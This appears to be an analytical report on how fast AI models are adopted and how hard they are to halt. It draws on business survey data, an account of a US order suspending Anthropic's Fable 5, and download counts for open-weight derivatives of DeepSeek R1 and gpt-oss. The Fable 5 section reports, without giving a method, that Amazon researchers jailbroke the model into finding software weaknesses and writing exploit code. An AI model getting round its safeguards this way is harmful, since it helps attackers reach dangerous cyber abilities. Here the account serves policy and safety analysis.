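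Use of a typical model rose, peaked and fell. The fitted peak came after 4.0 years for models released in 2019, 3.4 years for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. Among models already past their peak, each later release year was associated with a 27 percent shorter time to peak and a 23 percent shorter lifespan. Release year predicted time to peak and lifespan better than a model's size or whether its weights were public.

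Some of this shortening could come from the method. Models from 2023 have been out for at most about three years, so any that will take four years to peak can't yet appear among those that have peaked. Trišović left out models that were still rising and found that the result held when the analysis required a minimum age, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Papers also come out months after the work behind them, so actual use peaks earlier than publications suggest. A commercial API customer can also switch models much faster than a scientist halfway through a study.

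Trišović notes that when a developer withdraws a model, scientists lose working procedures and may be unable to reproduce earlier results. A newer model doesn't fully solve this, because its outputs may not be comparable with the old ones. A business that must explain last year's decisions to an auditor could have a similar problem.

### Firms take up AI more slowly than they change models

Official surveys count the firms that use AI at all, and by this measure AI spreads much more slowly. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses, drawn in rotation from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau asks whether each business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks.

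In the survey period ending on 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of US firms with employees had used AI, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The formula used for ChatGPT's users gives a doubling time of about 22 months. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the Census Bureau changed "Artificial Intelligence" in its question to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, following an executive order. The new wording doesn't seem to have made much difference, since the share was 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 percent just after.

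Firms had expected the slow pace. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of those surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was close to that forecast or slightly above it.

Other sources give far higher numbers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put adoption among Ramp's customers at 56.8 percent in October. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figure is the best one for US firms in general, most of which are small. In early autumn 2026, the Census share was about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees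 and 23 percent among those with fewer than five.

Ramp's adoption index counts any business that paid for an AI product during the month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software and how heavily businesses use AI. Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census one, probably because Ramp's customers differ from other firms. The omissions can't explain the gap, since including free tools and built-in features would raise Ramp's figure further.

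Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses accounted for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while a typical firm in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. Halting a leading model would therefore interrupt much of the work at a few companies, mostly in technology, finance and technical services, but very little at the typical firm.

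Younger firms may become dependent sooner, because a company that starts out with AI has no earlier way of working to return to. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that 10 percent of the small firms founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, a level that firms founded earlier took far longer to reach.

So firms that already use AI can quickly switch their work to a new model, although most US firms still don't use AI. For a halt soon after release, how quickly existing customers switch matters much more than how quickly new firms adopt AI.

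### A halt in week one, month one and month six

In the first week after a new model's release, most businesses could return to the model they used the week before, because they still have their instructions, tests and contract for it. Fable 5 was withdrawn in June after only three days. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 61 percent that month, down from 65 percent in May but about the same as in April. These figures give little sign that customers left Anthropic in large numbers.

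When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on the gateway recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Teams apparently formed little attachment to the model in three days. The high share of new teams exaggerates this, however, because many more teams can try a model in a month than in three days.

A halt in week one could still interrupt work under way. By April 2026, 59 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway belonged to requests in which the model called a tool, such as a database or another program. Agents often call tools many times in one task. A sudden halt could leave a task half finished, for example with an invoice sent but not recorded. If the danger allowed a delay of a few hours, a developer could avoid much of this by refusing new tasks and letting current ones finish.

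Someone would usually be around to deal with the interruption from a halt. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at the weekend, much like their other card spending. Stevens takes this as evidence that people still direct most of the work. Agents that people start each morning and leave running until evening would produce the same pattern, so it is weaker evidence that anyone is watching at a given moment. A halt on a Friday night would still interrupt less than one on a Tuesday morning.

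After a month, businesses may be using the model for much more work. Halting Sonnet 4.6 at that point would have stopped most of the Sonnet family's traffic on the gateway. Some customers would have finished testing and rewritten their instructions for the new version, and those instructions might work less well with the old one. But a month is a short time to retrain staff or redesign a process, and most of what a business did before would still be possible. A careful team would probably need days of work to switch back to the earlier model, provided the developer still offered it.

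At six months, a halt may again interrupt less work in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most of the Sonnet family's traffic on Vercel's gateway in January 2026, but very little of it by April. In July, 81 percent of the gateway's tokens ran on models added in the previous six months. Halting an older model would not affect most of its customers, because they would already have stopped using it.

The customers who remained would be harder to move. In July, Sonnet 4.5 still accounted for 1.3 percent of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic, although newer versions were available. Some of that spending is probably due to neglect, such as an old program that nobody has updated, and some will come from businesses that chose the model carefully and have reasons to keep it. Disruption per customer therefore tends to rise as a model ages, even after its total use has begun to fall. At six months,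 the worst case would be a model without a good successor, because it would still be widely used and its users would be settled.

Many businesses now have a second supplier ready. In February, Kharazian (2026) put the share of businesses paying both OpenAI and Anthropic at 16 percent, twice the share a year earlier. Ramp's October figures imply a further rise. Of its customers, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must have paid both, which is half of those paying for AI.

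A second account doesn't guarantee a tested replacement, because the engineers may use one supplier and the sales team the other. Switching is also likely to be hardest for work where errors can have legal or financial consequences, such as back-office tasks. In April, 87 percent of Vercel customers' spending on back-office agents went to Anthropic. A business would want to test a substitute before trusting it with such work, and an automatic fallback leaves no time for testing.

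Other suppliers would also need enough computing power. Customers can move a lot of work when they choose to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from under 1 percent of the gateway's tokens in April to a quarter in July. A halt of a leading model could send a similar share of traffic elsewhere within hours rather than three months, and some of those requests would probably hit the other suppliers' usage limits.

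Easy switching helps least if the halt covers every model with the same dangerous ability, because customers could then switch only to weaker models. Those would be enough for the many companies that already prefer cheaper models for routine work. But early users who adopted a model because no earlier one could do their task would have no replacement.

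## Claude Fable 5: released, suspended after three days, restored

The US government halted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after it went on sale. The order named one company and concerned only foreigners, but it ended access for everyone within hours.

### On sale in many places on the first day

Anthropic released the model in two versions on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

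Other companies began selling Fable 5 the same day. AWS (2026) announced it on Bedrock and on a second service that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its programming assistant, on the web, on phones and in the main programming tools. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* describes a gateway that connected customers to the model through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

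### How far it spread in three days

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protested on 12 June that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This can only sensibly mean people who had access to the model. Anthropic did not say how many had used it, and there are good reasons to think the number was far smaller.

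GitHub offered Fable 5 in Copilot only on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, and introduced it gradually. On the Business and Enterprise plans, it was off by default. To switch it on, an administrator had to agree that Anthropic could keep the organisation's requests and answers for up to 30 days. No data was kept for the other Claude models in Copilot. At a company with 10,000 programmers on Copilot, none could have used Fable 5 there until an administrator agreed, and many companies would have wanted a lawyer to review the terms first.

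The best public measure of early use comes from Vercel. Within four days, Fable 5 reached 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model just below it. That is 18 percent of the two models' combined requests, a lot for a model that cost twice as much. But Vercel's customers probably adopt new models faster than most businesses, and the figure counts requests rather than users, so one programmer running an agent can add thousands.

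OpenRouter's traffic shows a smaller effect, at least for Anthropic as a whole. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, an analysis of OpenRouter's data, reports that Anthropic's share of the tokens customers sent through the marketplace rose from 19.1 percent in the week before the release to 20.7 percent in the week that began with it. If its share had stayed the same, Anthropic would have received about 0.5 trillion fewer tokens that week. Fable 5's own use may have been much higher than that, because work that moved to it from Opus 4.8 would not change Anthropic's total. The model was also on sale for only about half of that week.

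Fable 5 was available almost everywhere within a day, and keen programmers had begun using it heavily, but it had probably reached only a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI.

### From a warning to an order in one day

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday 11 June that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies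 also called officials that evening or the next morning.

By Friday morning the matter had reached the president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary. Officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic did not take them down, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm.

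The times of the events that followed come from companies' customer notices, as copied by outage-monitoring services. Anthropic's notice is in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Amazon's is in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, is in Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The one from Notion, which makes office software, is in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

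| Event | Eastern time | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the order | Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | 0 |
| Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon posts notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min |
| Users have lost access, according to Axios | about 10 pm | about 4 h 40 min |
| Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 11:04 pm | 5 h 43 min |
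| Netlify reports that requests are failing | Saturday 13 June, 4:25 am | 11 h 4 min |

A notice shows when a company told its customers, which may be some time before or after the model stopped. Netlify's requests, for instance, had probably been failing for hours by 4:25 am. GitHub's notice is dated 12 June but gives no time.

The halt delay was between three and four days. The warning took about two and a half days to reach the White House. The government then decided in less than a day, and the companies carried out the decision in five or six hours. OpenAI took longer to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025, even though the decision was its own and millions of people could see the fault. With Fable 5, skilled outsiders were looking for weaknesses and could contact the government directly.

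Anthropic could probably have stopped the model even faster. It was still arguing with officials that afternoon, and it presumably spent some of the time after 5:21 pm reading the order and working out its requirements.

### Why an order about foreigners ended access for everyone

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The letter therefore covered access by a German programmer in Texas or by Anthropic's own foreign employees.

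Anthropic needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request, so blocking by location, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, would not have been enough. It could not reliably check nationality in real time. An API request identifies only the customer's account, which may belong to a company whose software serves people of many nationalities. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build a system for checking passports, so the only sure way to exclude every foreigner that evening was to suspend access for all users.

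The government may have intended this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. Two reported demands support this view, since neither distinguished between Americans and foreigners. At 1 pm the government had asked for both models to come down altogether, and an official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

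It isn't clear that the law allows such an order. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence. That power concerns exports, and nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad, since the weights don't move. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it refused, and it complied but objected publicly. A developer willing to go to court might have kept its model online for longer.

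### Why one company's compliance was enough

The government sent the order to Anthropic alone, and Anthropic passed it on. Amazon notified customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon runs Bedrock on its own systems, so the model would have stayed available there if Amazon had ignored the request. But Amazon had little reason to ignore it, because it had raised the alarm itself. Anthropic later said it still had to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the model had gone offline on all three.

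Companies that only pass requests on did not have to decide whether to stop offering Fable 5. Netlify did not host the model, so its customers' requests failed once Anthropic suspended it. Notion switched Fable 5 off in its product and moved the automated assistants its customers had built with the model to Opus 4.8.

The suspension would have stopped far less use if only one host had complied. OpenRouter lists five hosts for Fable 5: Anthropic's own API, two Amazon services, Google and Microsoft. In its later figures, the busiest host carries 55.5 percent of the model's tokens on the marketplace. Withdrawing only that host would give an initial reach of 0.555, but the reach would be far lower in practice because OpenRouter automatically sends failed requests to another host. If the other hosts had enough capacity, most customers would hardly have noticed.

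Because all the hosts obeyed, reach by use was close to 1. The halt could not undo what people had already done with the model, such as finding and recording a weakness in a program. But Anthropic had kept users' requests and Fable 5's answers, so it could search three days of records for misuse.

### The dispute over the danger

Fortune (2026) reported that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official said anything at that level would have to wait until the government's own systems were better protected. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access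 when officials first raised it.

Anthropic replied that, in the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were bound to be found. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if each one were a reason to recall a model.

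Anthropic added on 30 June that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had identified the same weaknesses. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

This is strong evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless, although the tests were Anthropic's own. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because a method that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one that only a model of this class can manage. Tests on weaker models can't rule that out. The main question on 12 June was what else the method could unlock. Anthropic says it exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos class, and the government has published nothing to contradict this. A short pause while both sides tested the method would have been easy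 to defend, but an immediate export ban lasting more than two weeks needed better evidence than the public has seen.

Outside experts mostly criticised the government. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that people need a model to answer when defending their own systems. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* called export controls a blunt tool, and members of Congress questioned this new use of them in a letter of 18 June.

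Transformer criticized the procedure more than the idea of stopping a model. It argued that governments probably need the power to block dangerous models, as Anthropic itself had said. But the administration made this decision without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and after customers had started using the model. It was also already feuding with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

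Several people involved thought personal friction had made things worse. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the choice of instrument to haste, a clash of personalities and a government struggling to keep up with the technology. If they are right, bad relations partly explain the speed of the decision, and a government on good terms with a developer might take longer to order a halt, or might get one just by asking.

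### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The letter giving permission also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its users were known organisations, so they could be listed, which would be impossible for a model on public sale.

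The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Notion's customers had been without Fable 5 for 18 days and 19 hours. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow "as quickly as possible", so restoring access took longer than cutting it off.

According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote in his letter that the licence requirement was being dropped because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic itself also promised that, for models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards and set aside computing power for their research.

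The technical change was small by comparison. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. However, the new classifier blocks harmless requests in ordinary programming more often than the old one did.

Officials had first said the model must stay offline until the government had strengthened its own defences. None of the reported commitments concerns this. Those defences may have improved in the meantime, or the government may have accepted that a better classifier and closer cooperation were enough.

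### What people used in the meantime

Many users probably moved to another Claude model, which took the least effort. All the other Claude models stayed available, and Notion made the switch for its customers. But the suspension coincided with the launch of a strong Chinese rival, and several commentators concluded that the order had driven customers to that rival.

The rival was Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.AI released it to subscribers of its programming plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. Most hosts charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. On one ranking of models for building web pages, GLM-5.2 was second, behind Fable 5.

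*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic then fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent, and concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Some of its dates are wrong. It says GLM-5.2 was released one day after the ban, but the weights came out four days after the ban. It also says Fable 5 returned on 3 July instead of 1 July.

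The starting figure of zero for GLM is also misleading, because it evidently leaves out the older GLM-5.1. The weekly GLM shares match the daily traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, but the same analysis shows GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8 percent of the total. The last column of the table adds GLM-5.1 back from the daily figures, with an estimate for 21 June, a day the analysis omits.

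| Week in June 2026 | All tokens, in trillions | Anthropic's tokens, in trillions | Anthropic's share | GLM share as published | Share of both GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9 to 15 | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 16 to 22 | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23 to 29 | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% |

GLM did gain about six percentage points of share. Anthropic lost 3.1 points measured from the week Fable 5 launched, but only 1.5 measured from the week before. It still handled over 20% more tokens at the end of June than at the beginning. Other developers lost share too. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points between the second week and the fourth, more than Anthropic did.

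The daily figures fit a rush from Fable 5 to GLM even less well. On the three days after the suspension, GLM-5.1 handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than before. Two of those days fell on a weekend, but Monday was also below the earlier average. GLM traffic jumped only on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 came out, and reached 600 billion tokens on Wednesday. Oddly, more than half of that went to the old GLM-5.1, which lost most of it again by Friday. Even so, the release of a new model brought the customers, after the loss of Fable 5 had failed to send them to GLM over the weekend.

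Much of this early use was light. In GLM-5.2's first full week, its daily tokens on Vercel's gateway grew about 27-fold and its number of customers there about 80-fold, a Vercel executive told CNBC, as Quartz (2026) reported. Average use per customer must therefore have fallen by about two thirds, as you would expect if most newcomers were just trying the model.

The order may still have helped GLM-5.2 indirectly. On 2 July, Chen and Soni cited experts in Reuters who thought the curbs on Anthropic and the delayed public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for the Chinese model. Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that developers increasingly saw a risk in relying only on American hosted models. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from that of the model's low price. The shift towards Chinese models also began before the order. According to Quartz,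 US companies had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens on OpenRouter to Chinese models every week since early February.

Chen and Soni also reported that GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. That ranking compares individual models, and Anthropic's models together still handled about two and a half times as many tokens as the two GLM models in the last full week of June. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

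Anyone who did move to GLM-5.2 was at least safe from the kind of order that had stopped Fable 5. The day after Z.AI published the weights, Willison found nine companies offering the model on OpenRouter. The licence let anyone run it, so none of them would have had to stop if Z.AI had asked.

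## DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss: hundreds of derivatives in a week

Nine companies were running GLM-5.2 for customers within a day, and companies that do this with an open-weight model are easy to find. Derivatives are harder to track because so many people make them. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and outsiders published more than 550 derivatives of it within seven days. By then, DeepSeek's own pages had less than a fifth of the downloads.

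### How Hugging Face keeps count

The Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, is the main place where developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the Hub had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Each model has a repository, a page with the weights, some settings and usually a description. Anyone with an account can create a repository.

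The Hub relies on uploaders to record where a model came from. The entries collected for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* include a "base_model" field for the parent and another field for the type of relation, such as further training or compression. Someone who compresses R1 would enter "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1" as the parent. But people forget to fill in the field or fill it in wrongly. An authority listing derivatives to remove would start with this field, and anyone who wanted to stay off the list could leave it blank.

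Download counts are an imprecise measure of how often people download a model. A large model consists of dozens of files, so counting every file would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub instead counts requests for certain "query files", by default a small settings file. It counts requests that only check whether the file has changed, for example, as well as those that fetch it, so a program can add to the total without receiving any weights. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complains of the opposite problem, that people were fetching a model's weights without the counter increasing.

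Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on home computers. A GGUF repository often offers the same model at several levels of compression, and each file downloaded is counted separately. Someone who copies a repository with ten files adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face believes that most people take only one. The public figures also include repeat downloads by the same person, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

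### R1's first two weeks

DeepSeek released eight models together. R1 and a related model, R1-Zero, were far too large for a home computer. The other six were derivatives, which DeepSeek made by taking smaller models from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba and from Meta's Llama family and training them further on R1's answers.

By 15:00 UTC the same day, three accounts that specialise in compressing models had opened at least nine repositories for compressed versions of the smaller models. A repository for a compressed version of the full R1 opened within the next twelve hours. The files may have been uploaded a little after the repositories opened, but the halt window for the original weights was hours at most.

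The table gives the totals after one week and after nearly two. The later figures come from fdaudens, a Hugging Face user who kept a running count.

| | Day 7 | Day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 8 | 8 |
| Downloads of the originals | about 540,000 | about 2 million |
| Derivatives | more than 550 | more than 800 |
| Downloads of the derivatives | about 2.5 million | more than 6 million |
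| Originals' share of all downloads | 18% | about 25% |

Outsiders published about 79 derivatives a day in the first week and about 42 a day over the next six days. Many were compressed versions, which are quick to make. Downloads were very uneven. One compressed version of a smaller model had a million downloads in the first week, nearly twice as many as the eight originals combined.

If DeepSeek had deleted its eight repositories on day seven, it would have removed the pages that accounted for 540,000 of the 3,040,000 downloads up to then, or about 18 percent. Copies that people had already made would have remained. The deletion would probably have reduced future supply by less than 18 percent, because people who found the original gone could have taken a derivative or a re-upload instead. Some derivatives of open-weight models lack the original's safeguards, so the versions that remain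 after a halt can be more dangerous than the one it removes.

An order to Hugging Face would have been much more effective than one to DeepSeek, because Hugging Face could have taken down all 558 or so repositories at once. Private copies would still have remained. For example, the *DeepSeek* page of Unity, a university computing cluster in Massachusetts, lists a copy of the R1 models that the cluster downloaded on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the release. All the cluster's users can share that copy without downloading it from Hugging Face again. Several governments blocked DeepSeek's own app, but that did not affect any copy of the weights.

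### gpt-oss in August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that let anyone change them and pass them on. According to Hugging Face, the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary computers have.

About a week after the release, these were the five most downloaded versions:

| Version | Publisher | Downloads |
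|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 2.0 million |
| gpt-oss-20b, converted for Apple computers | LM Studio | 750,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 430,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GGUF | Unsloth | 380,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GGUF | LM Studio | 330,000 |

These five alone had 3.9 million downloads, compared with about 3 million for R1's originals and all their derivatives in their first week. OpenAI's two repositories accounted for 62 percent of the 3.9 million. Their share of all gpt-oss downloads must have been lower, because the table leaves out the less popular derivatives, but it was probably still well above DeepSeek's 18 percent.

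The likely reason is that OpenAI's small model was already in a form people could run at home, while most people who wanted the full R1 had to wait for someone to compress it. A developer that publishes its own compressed versions keeps more of the downloads on pages it can later take down.

Most downloads of gpt-oss-120b came after the first week. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives totals of 429,000 downloads by day 7, 2.7 million by day 30, 10.3 million by day 90 and 21.5 million by day 180. By 23 May 2026, the model had 37.8 million downloads. The first week accounts for only about 1 percent of that total, so withdrawing the model on day 7 could still have prevented many downloads from the official page.

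### A forecast that was fifty times too high

If early growth predicted later growth, an authority could tell within days which models were about to spread widely. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to make such predictions with a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási had devised in 2013 for the citations of scientific papers. The number of derivatives that a model has t months after its release is

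c(t) = m × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 over time. The parameter λ, which Bhandari and colleagues call relative fitness, represents the model's appeal and determines the final total, m × (exp(λ) − 1). Φ reaches one half after exp(μ) months, so a larger immediacy, μ, means a slower start. Longevity, σ, determines how spread out the growth is. The factor m only sets the scale. It was 30 in the citation formula, roughly the number of references in a paper, but derivatives have no comparable number, so here it is 1.

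The idea behind the formula is easier to see in the rate of growth, which follows by differentiation:

c′(t) = λ × p(t) × (c(t) + m)

The function p(t) describes interest in the model, which rises after the release and then fades. New derivatives arrive faster if the model is appealing, if interest is near its peak and if many derivatives already exist, perhaps because people choose what others are using. For example, with λ = 7, μ = 1 and σ = 1, a model has 2 derivatives after one month, 32 after 2.7 months, 360 after 7.4 months and eventually nearly 1,100. Raising λ from 7 to 8 would nearly triple the final total.

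Bhandari and colleagues collected data through Hugging Face's public interface. They used tags and names to identify models that outsiders had trained further, and added them up month by month for each parent. They left out the oldest models, such as GPT-2, because the Hub's dates for them are years too late. They then fitted the curve to the monthly totals by adjusting λ, μ and σ. Only 52 of the 4,121 parents in their data accounted for 80 percent of the derivatives, so an authority that could pick those parents out early would have few models to watch.

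The fitting failed for ten of the fifty models with the most derivatives. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. But all ten models came out between July and September 2024, so they were among the newest in the data, and a few monthly totals may not have been enough to estimate three parameters. Anyone deciding on a halt would need forecasts for new models in particular.

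Some of the fits that did work are also useless for long-run prediction, even though they can follow past data well. For Meta's Llama-2-7b, λ is 17.2, which implies a final total of about 30 million derivatives, ten times the number of models of all kinds on the Hub in August 2026. The fitted curve would need centuries to get near that total.

The paper also applies the formula to downloads. Hugging Face publishes only the current total for each model, so Bhandari and colleagues had saved the totals daily since September 2024. For older models they had missed the early growth, and the curve fitted poorly. But they had R1's totals for its first 20 days, and used them to forecast 1.3 billion downloads by 5 April 2025, 75 days after its release.

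Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million downloads of R1 by 23 May 2026, more than a year after that date, so the forecast was at least 52 times too high. It should have looked doubtful at the time, because it was nearly four times the 339 million downloads that Lambert and Brand give for all leading open language models combined up to March 2025.

Hugging Face's totals sometimes go down, as a user reports in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, but a correction is very unlikely to have removed more than a billion downloads. The formula explains the error better. With m at 1, a total of 1.3 billion requires an exponent of about 21, and 24.8 million requires about 17, so overestimating the exponent by less than a quarter was enough to produce the error. After 20 days, downloads were still climbing steeply, so the data contained very little information about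 where the curve would level off.

### Why the totals disagree

The 24.8 million recorded downloads are also only a rough guide to how widely people used R1, because software developers often have a program download a small model each time they test a change to their code.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove many of the repeat downloads. It counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. On the public counter, the most downloaded model alone had 2.17 billion by March 2025, according to data collected for the *Model Atlas*.

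Old models still seemed too popular after this cleaning. One reason was that automatic tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, kept downloading a small Meta model that hardly anyone used for anything else. For some of their rankings, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

By that measure, R1 was the most downloaded model created in the year to August 2025, with 2.8 percent of the downloads. But on the public counter, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the same year, had 175 million downloads by May 2026, seven times as many as R1. The cleaned figures better indicate how many people deliberately chose a model, which is closer to what people planning a halt need to know.

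The choice of models affects download totals just as much. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, compared its totals with those of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. OpenAI came first in CAISI's count because that count included GPT-2, a model from 2019. Interconnects left out GPT-2 and compressed versions of models, and filtered out sudden jumps of ten million downloads or more. *The ATOM Report* itself gives two totals for the roughly 1,500 models it tracks, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", possibly because only one is filtered.

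Hugging Face's own figures are hard to reconcile too. In the company's spring 2026 report, about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. In its summer report, 85.6 percent did, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That would leave about 426,000 models with 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. New models can't explain the fall, because adding them doesn't reduce old ones' downloads. Either Hugging Face changed how it counts, or one of the figures is wrong.

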